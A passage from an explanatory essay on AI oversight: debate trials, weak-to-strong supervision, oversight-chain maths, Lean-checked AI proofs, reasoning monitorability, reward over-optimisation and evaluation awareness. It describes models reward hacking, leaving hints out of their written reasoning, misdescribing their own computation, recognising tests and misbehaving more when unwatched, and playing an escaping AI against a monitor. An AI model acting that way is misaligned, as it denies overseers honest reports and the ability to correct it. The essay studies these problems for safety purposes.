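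In a human trial from October 2026 that used no hidden text, Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Pooling several judges' votes after the debate and giving confident judges more weight produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

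These gains are real but modest. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time, and a judge who is wrong about four times in ten is a weak safeguard. The debate group also had more room to improve than the group with an adviser because it started lower, and the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having outside experts verify them. Still, the debates moved people towards the truth even though many had started out believing the opposite.

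### What overseers already believe

The judges in that trial did not know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. Most real overseers do know, because they are checking an answer it has already given. This makes them prone to automation bias and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies of this situation. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. After talking to the model, participants got 71% right, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

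Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a very simple form of debate. They did no better overall than the rest, but they were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. That is encouraging because an overseer's job is to catch errors. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

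The second study gave people much more opportunity to catch mistakes. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about twenty minutes of online research per question. After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a second wave that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers suspect that people became more confident in an answer's conclusion after finding support for some of its other claims, as might happen with a wrong answer about surgery that contains true statements about anatomy.

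Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers and averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups. Two outscored all 106 freelancers, and two did very badly. Ten people are too few to show that overseers do better without AI help, but the result suggests that seeing the model's answers added little.

An earlier, more hopeful result also looks weaker now. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse if they talked to the model for more than one turn. The successful participants may simply have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers for the rest. That strategy works only while people can answer questions that the model can't.

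### Weaker models as supervisors

People are too slow to check everything that AI systems produce, so companies also use AI models as supervisors. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models could outperform their weaker supervisors. This is probably because the strong model already has much of the relevant ability, and the weak model's answers show it which task to perform. But if the weak model keeps making the same kind of mistake, the strong model may learn it too.

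Reward hacking makes this problem worse over long training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), using a smaller model's verdicts as the reward. When the smaller model judged on its own, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

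The team then had a second copy of the trained model criticise each solution before the judge ruled on it. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. This is good evidence that debate can protect a weaker judge during training, at least when the difference in ability is small. The judge in this experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The team also had to limit the length of the critiques, because without a limit the critic soon won almost every exchange.

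Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers, and found that it did in three of five pairs of models. In one of those three, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of logic puzzles, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it judged Pro's answers much better after reading a critique of them. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

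Critics helped only if they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested their claims. In one pair where the critic didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. This drop resembles automation bias, except that the overseer trusting the machine is also an AI model. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could run the same test before relying on a particular judge.

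Carro and colleagues' trial also used AI judges, with mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, because a judge that is nearly as capable has little to learn from them and one that is far weaker can't evaluate their arguments.

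### Chains of overseers

If people can check a system moderately more capable than they are, they might use it to check a still more capable one, and so on up to a system far more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates when such a chain should succeed.

They treat oversight as a contest and rate both sides with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the system it oversees has rating $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

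$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

These are ratings for a particular task, and they can differ a lot from a system's general ability, *g*. Engels and colleagues assume that below some minimum level $g_1$ extra ability makes no difference, because one toddler is as hopeless at chess as another. Above a higher level $g_2$ it stops making a difference again, because two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

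$$E(g)=E_1+\alpha\,(g-g_1)$$

where $E_1$ is the rating at the minimum level. The slope α says how much general ability counts in the task. If α is 2, a lead of 100 points in general ability becomes 200 points in the task, and if α is one half it becomes 50. The overseer and the overseen system have separate lines, because finding a fault and hiding one are different skills. A task can therefore favour the overseer even when both sides are equally intelligent.

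Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that the task favours the overseer by *A* points. If people divide a general gap of *D* points into *n* equal steps, and every step has to succeed, the chain succeeds with probability

$$p(n)=\left(1+10^{(D/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

If a system is 400 points more capable than its overseer, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the task, the two cancel out and the overseer wins half the time. If the gap is split into two steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 points more capable, so the same advantage puts it 200 points ahead. Each overseer then wins 76% of the time, and both win about 58% of the time. Without the advantage, each of the two steps succeeds only 24% of the time, and both succeed less than 6% of the time.

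| Steps across a 400-point gap | Task favours the overseer by 400 points | Task favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 55.7% | 3.2% |

Each extra step makes the individual contests easier but adds another chance to fail. Across this gap, two steps beat one only if the task favours the overseer by more than about 174 points. For equal slopes of 1, Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the task favours neither side, and their calculations suggest the same when it favours the system being overseen. Extra steps help more across larger gaps. With the same 400-point advantage and a gap of 1,000 points, a single step succeeds 3% of the time and a chain of five about 25%.

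To find realistic ratings, the researchers had language models play four games. Mafia is a party game in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two answers. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. For a general gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The rates were lower still for larger gaps.

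The trends as AI becomes more capable are more encouraging than the success rates. In Debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not, so oversight seemed to improve as AI did. Recchia and colleagues reasonably object that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. Overseers of a superintelligence would face harder questions as the system improved.

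In the games, a prompt told the models to play a part, and a model that plays an escaping AI badly may do better or worse in reality. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far less capable than a superintelligence, so any conclusion about a superintelligence is an extrapolation. The formula also multiplies the chances of success at each step as if the steps were independent. The Go programs that lost to the same trick suggest that related systems can share a weakness, in which case one mistake could get through every step.

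I would be wrong to read these percentages as forecasts, but they do show how demanding the problem is.

A nuclear reactor in the United States is supposed to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and none of the four games comes close to that reliability. The risk would also accumulate if people had to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. With a 10% chance of failure each time, they would more likely than not have lost control by the seventh generation.

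### Which tasks remain checkable

Checking is most reliable when a test that doesn't depend on the system can settle whether the answer is right. Such tests exist for puzzles, calculations, and mathematical proofs that a computer can verify line by line. Anyone can check a completed sudoku for repeated digits, no matter how capable the system that solved it. But a test covers only what somebody thought to include, so a payroll program that passes every test of whether it pays people correctly can still leak their bank details.

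Other work has faults that are hard to find but easy to recognise once somebody points them out. A legal brief may misquote a judgment on page 60, or an analysis may leave out a column of data. An overseer can judge such work even if she could not have done it, provided she has a capable critic and checks the faults it reports herself. The experiments with critics support this for code and logic puzzles, where the researchers knew the right answers.

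Checking is weakest when no short test exists and an expert could dispute every objection, as with a research programme or an economic strategy. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate might break such proposals into smaller claims that a judge could evaluate. People can sometimes judge a proposal by its results instead, if the results come quickly and mistakes can be reversed. For example, a bus company can try a new timetable in one district for a month. This wouldn't work for a nuclear deterrence plan, because a government couldn't start again if the plan failed.

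Whether a powerful system is aligned is one of the hardest things to check. Overseers would have to establish that it has no hidden aims, and no test comes close to covering every situation it might meet. Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers may also start out biased in its favour, because a system that has been right about so much else seems likely to be right about itself. Overseers can look for clues in its chain of thought, but only if they can follow the reasoning and it reflects what the system is doing.

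## Can people understand a system whose reasoning goes beyond theirs?

A driver who follows her satnav to an unfamiliar village can verify that it got her there. But she may not understand why it sent her the long way round a reservoir, and she can't predict which route it will give her tomorrow if there is a flood.

Understanding an answer means knowing why it is right, well enough to explain it or use the idea elsewhere. Verifying it means confirming that it is right. Predicting a system means knowing in advance what it will do in a new situation. People can often do one of these without the others. Fishermen could predict the tides long before anyone could explain them, and seismologists can explain earthquakes but can't say when the next one will happen.

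People can also predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Suppose a club chess player watches a grandmaster play a beginner. He can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because if he could, he would play as well as she does. But he can be almost certain that she will win. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 about Garry Kasparov, the former world champion.

The spectator's forecast depends on knowing what the grandmaster wants. If somebody had paid her to lose, he would confidently predict the wrong winner, and he might not notice anything odd in her play until late in the game. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's aims could foresee roughly where its plans would lead without following the steps, but if they were mistaken about its aims, its skill would only make a bad result more likely. The spectator also has an advantage that overseers would lack, since the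 rules of chess allow only three results and let the players do nothing but move pieces.

### Proofs that arrived before explanations

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began to produce mathematics that people could verify but not yet understand. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

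The rest depended on human readers, who soon found mistakes. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the papers had borrowed. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found that only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

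Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that had no Lean version. Some of those were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague could not verify the paper, and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

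A much larger case followed in November. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from a simple set mathematicians already understand, lie on a single line. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate. Many mathematicians regard the hypothesis as the most important open problem in their subject.

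On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to read them all. Alpöge had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

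The next day the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They had "full confidence" in it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland's separate checks also covered a broader version of the hypothesis, for related formulas called Dirichlet L-functions.

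By early December, mathematicians had very strong grounds to think that the hypothesis was true but still could not fully explain why. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist, said that no human yet completely understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay Alpöge, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules, written before AI could do such work, require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay doesn't imply that it doubts the proof.

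Opinions differ on how much this matters. In a New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said that mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the work and compared it to strip-mining, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

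Tao's verdict may be premature. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo soon released a draft that explains some of the methods. At the end of November, Datta (2026) wrote in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had reportedly shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines, which would take about 21 hours to read at one line a second. There is also a precedent in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker relative of the hypothesis. When researchers analyzed that proof, they found many familiar ideas in a new combination, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. But he suspected that Alpöge and Claude's proof was quite different.

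People may come to understand a machine's reasoning some time after they have verified its result. Mathematicians can wait, because nobody is harmed if the explanation takes five years. A company or an army that uses AI to move faster than its rivals would lose some of that speed by waiting.

### What a proof checker establishes

Lean relies on a small piece of code called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out.

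A proof can pass the kernel and still not prove what its author meant. Lean's standard subtraction for counting numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgot this could write a statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove. The kernel would accept the proof because every step follows, but the conjecture would remain open. Maynard, who thought the Riemann proof was 98% or 99% likely to be right, warned of this kind of mismatch before the checks were complete.

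The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore tested four things, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) sets out in the words of their joint statement:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem he proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, some of them in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

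The formal statement was also older than the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have chosen an easier statement to prove. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that it came from a project to build up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib. Sutherland found no hidden assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

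This is an encouraging example of how people can use a system without trusting it. The volunteers did not need to know whether Claude was honest or what its goals were. They guarded against malicious code in the files by running their checks on an inert copy of the proof. People still had to understand the question, but it is short compared with the 17-million-line answer.

However, the check shows nothing about what Claude will do next or whether a theorem is new or interesting. It would work just as well on a proof from a system with terrible aims.

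Most decisions have no such checker. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city close two of its five fire stations and buy faster engines. The council can't check this recommendation against a set of axioms, because it depends on traffic, the age of the buildings and how the council weighs money against lives. Some of the facts will be clear only after the stations close. If the council asked for a proof that the plan was safe, somebody would first have to define "safe". Such definitions often go wrong even for simple machines. If an engineer defined a safe lift as one that never opens its doors between floors, a lift that never opens its doors at all could be proved safe.

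AI may surpass people mainly in subjects where such checks exist. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so that AI could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. That would be reassuring, because people could verify the answers they understand least.

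Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson, arguing in a post quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI. He has a point, since a developer can measure whether a new model solves more problems than the old one. But that measurement doesn't show whether the model has the right aims, so a developer could make rapid, well-verified progress on capability and learn little about the model's aims.

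### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If people can't follow a system's reasoning, perhaps they can learn it from the system. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It might therefore have learned concepts that no person had thought of.

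AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of internal numbers. The researchers took positions in which the program rated one line of play clearly higher than another. They compared the numbers along the two lines and searched for patterns that were consistently stronger along the higher-rated one. Each pattern was a possible chess concept, without a name or an explanation.

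They then put the candidates through two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable to another machine. An earlier version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the concept practised on positions that illustrated it, and then had to choose better moves in new positions. Second, the concept had to be novel, which meant that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

Four of the world's leading grandmasters then took a three-stage test. They first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Next they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in those positions, without any explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, although some improved much more than others.

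The study is good evidence that human experts can learn some of the knowledge inside a superhuman system, but it is very small. It had four players and no comparison group who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the teaching rather than from chance or getting used to the puzzles. The researchers also threw out any concept that a weaker machine couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never faced the ideas that might have been hardest for people to grasp.

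Even a complete success would leave most people dependent on the grandmasters. A club player who wanted to know why AlphaZero gave up a bishop would have to trust their explanation. The grandmasters also learned only individual ideas, which is much less than being able to predict the program's play. Still, a few experts who understood the most dangerous ideas might be enough for oversight.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

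Unlike AlphaZero, many language models write out a chain of thought in ordinary language. Overseers can read that text, or they can analyse the numbers inside the network as the model runs.

Reading the chain of thought is the much easier method. A person, or more often a second AI model, checks the text for signs that the system misunderstood its task or plans to do something it shouldn't. Researchers call a chain of thought monitorable to the extent that a reader can use it to tell what the system is doing and why.

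A model's written reasoning can leave out a real cause of its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

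Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Both models mentioned the hints even less often on a set of harder, graduate-level science questions, so difficulty alone does not make a chain of thought more revealing. But the models could use a hint without writing anything down. A chain of thought should be more informative on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its working, and those probably include many of the long tasks on which a system could do the most harm.

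That advantage lasts only as long as people can read the system's reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder to monitor. The report is worth taking seriously because a company gains little from admitting this about its own flagship. This is only one model, and monitoring its reasoning may still be possible, but the report counts against the hope that overseers will be able to read the reasoning of more capable systems just because they could read that of earlier ones.

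The second method, interpretability, tries to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity, without relying on the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the network, one set of pathways estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

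The model had learned to add and had separately learned how people explain addition, so its inaccurate explanation was not necessarily an attempt to deceive. But an overseer who had only that explanation would still have been wrong about how the model reached its correct answer.

The researchers could also test their account by changing some of the model's internal activity and checking whether the output changed as they expected. These tests provide stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation alone. Still, the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, while an agent may run for days and produce millions of words.

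Interpretability is also better at finding things than at ruling them out. Researchers may find internal activity that corresponds to a plan to mislead the user, but if they find none, the plan could still lie in the part of the network that they can't yet explain. The claim that a program has no security flaws is hard to check for the same reason. Neither interpretability nor reading the system's written reasoning comes close to the certainty of a Lean proof, but together they can catch more than either alone, because the written reasoning covers the whole task and the internal evidence can show where it is misleading.

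### Medicines and markets

People safely use many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors gave patients general anaesthetics for more than a century without a good theory of how they worked, and researchers still argue about exactly how paracetamol relieves pain. Nobody can trace all the causes of the price of copper. If it is acceptable for doctors to use drugs they don't fully understand, it may seem odd to require a fuller understanding of AI.

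The objection is right that understanding is not always necessary. Doctors can rely on prediction instead. A trial compares thousands of people who take a drug with others who don't, and the results usually hold for later patients because the drug is the same substance inside and outside the trial. Similar testing works well for narrow software such as a bank's fraud filter, because the bank can measure how often the filter is right.

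Drug trials can miss dangers when the patients who later take the drug differ from the people tested. In the late 1950s doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with severe malformations, a risk that earlier tests had not revealed. A general-purpose AI system is constantly used in new situations, and its developer may replace it within months. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a model, unlike a drug, could behave differently when it is being tested.

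Markets are a closer comparison, because traders do notice rules and look for ways around them. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by roughly 9% and recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour. Regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation, but they and the exchanges limited the damage without one. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators soon introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too fast.

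People can manage something they don't understand if they can stop it in time and undo much of what it did. That works for a share price, but it would not work for an AI system that had copied itself to computers its operators couldn't reach, or for an attack that had already shut down a city's water supply. The less people can understand or predict a system, the more they need to be able to stop it before its mistakes become permanent.

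## Does alignment get harder as systems become more capable?

If people can't fully check or follow a system's work, they depend more on it having the right aims. There are good reasons to expect that greater capability will make this easier to ensure, and also that it will make it harder.

Greater capability could make alignment easier because many failures are misunderstandings. A weak assistant told to clear out an inbox may delete everything, while a better one can work out that the owner wants to keep her receipts and the letters from her solicitor. But a more capable system could also work out what its training actually rewards. It could use that knowledge to do its tasks better, or to score well without doing them as intended. It could also recognise when it is being tested.

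Both effects could be present in one system, so researchers have tried to measure them separately.

### Training too hard on an imperfect score

People can't grade every answer a model produces in training, so they compare some pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the main model to earn high scores from the reward model. If people usually preferred the longer answer, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and the main model may learn to write needlessly long answers. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the score but makes the answers worse.

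Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and then scored the results with the gold model.

Their simplest method was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The true reward, meaning the gold model's score, followed this curve:

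$$R(d)=d\,(a-bd)$$

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's (it is the square root of a statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The number *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the reward model's flaws reduce that gain. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.1, the true reward rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5, then falls back to zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than the original model's.

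Those values are round numbers for illustration. In the largest test, the researchers picked the best of 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a *d* of about 3.2. Reaching 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers. They had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), but the true reward again rose and then fell.

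Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. If *b* in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the peak would move from *d* = 5 to *d* = 10, and the true reward at the peak would rise from 2.5 to 5. With a larger reward model, developers can therefore train further before the answers get worse.

Gao and colleagues found that a main model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did not exploit the reward model's flaws sooner than one with 1.2 billion. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was about the same. This is evidence against the simplest version of the pessimistic view, in which more capable models exploit such flaws sooner, but it comes from two sizes of a model from the GPT-3 era. The researchers warned that neither was capable enough to manipulate the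 reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for one that was.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for training methods that use no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length, which fits the hopeful view.

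So over-optimisation seems to depend heavily on the quality of the judge. A company can build a larger reward model, but it can't scale up the judgment of the people whose preferences the model learns to predict. The gold model in the 2022 experiment was right by definition, so the experiment could not show what happens when people prefer an answer that only looks good.

### Consistent and erratic errors

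A bathroom scale can be wrong in two ways. It can read three kilograms too heavy every morning, or it can give a different wrong number each time. An AI system with the wrong goal should resemble the scale that is always too heavy. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error predominates as models improve and tasks get harder. They split errors with a standard formula from statistics:

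$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error and variance is the erratic part. The researchers called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. They repeated each task, usually at least 30 times, with models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

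The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more erratic their errors became. This was only partly because harder questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, longer attempts were more erratic than shorter ones and about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. Compared with those of smaller models, their mistakes were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

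If this pattern holds at much greater capability, it weakens the case for expecting a superintelligence to be a coherent adversary. The argument from instrumental convergence depends on a system pursuing the same unwanted aim through a long series of steps, and a system that goes wrong in a new direction each time would probably not finish them. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than a campaign against people.

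Erratic errors are also easier to reduce. When the team averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. But this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone, such as sending a bank payment, because a system can't repeat them and average the results.

The result is less comforting for rare, serious failures. If a model sabotages its task in 1% of runs, a squared-error measure counts 99% of its error as variance, because the model usually behaves well. But over a million runs, it would still sabotage its task about 10,000 times.

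The researchers also believe that the rewards in their tasks matched what people wanted. They warn that if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, consistent error could come to dominate as the system becomes more capable. Their study is therefore evidence against a coherent adversary arising by accident from ordinary tasks, but it provides little evidence about what flawed training might produce.

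### Does cheating spread?

A model that learns to cheat on programming exercises might cheat only on those exercises, or it might become less honest in general. In the second case, a small flaw in training would do much wider damage.

The OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether reward hacking causes misaligned behavior, using a version of o3-mini that reward hacked and a GPT-4o model trained on examples of reward hacking. Both models scored 0% on the main test of misaligned behavior. The researchers suspected a subtler effect, so they tested for deception on three other datasets and concluded that reward hacking does cause some misaligned behavior. They also found more of the internal activity they associate with a "toxic persona" in the GPT-4o model, even on questions where its answers showed no misalignment.

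Anthropic, too, reported in 2025 that reward hacking can spread into wider misbehavior. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), says recent evidence suggests that reward hacking is "highly generalizable". That is too strong as a general rule, given the 0% result. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously grades the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible". Reward hacking can spread, but how far seems to depend on how the model learned to cheat and on what the researchers test.

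More capable models might cheat more often because developers train them on longer and harder tasks, and it is harder to write a test for a week's work than for a ten-line program. If a test has gaps, training can reward the wrong behavior.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This ability isn't a sign of bad aims, but if a model recognises a test, the results can't show evaluators how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

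OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose during one experimental training run. In the same month, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reported that awareness grew predictably with size across 15 freely available models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters.

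That claim has not held up well. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covered 11 models in three families and found no uniform trend with size. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, larger models sometimes had a weaker internal signal of evaluation awareness than smaller ones. The 2025 study had excluded Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. That exclusion may explain part of the disagreement, but not the result for Gemma 2.

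Size may instead change how models recognise a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models relied on the prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation it described. If this pattern holds, changing a test's format won't be enough to disguise it from a capable model. Singh and Chaudhary also removed clues from the prompts and suppressed the models' internal signal of test awareness. Together, these changes altered the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had triggered high awareness. All of the models were small, so the result may not carry over to the leading ones.

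Safety tests can mislead if a model behaves worse when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic checked for this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal representation of being evaluated. Some kinds of misbehavior then increased modestly, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The ordinary tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was, but not by enough to make them useless.

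Developers will have to repeat that check for each new model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Counting such remarks underestimates how often models recognize tests, because Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use without writing anything about it.

### What developers found in 2026

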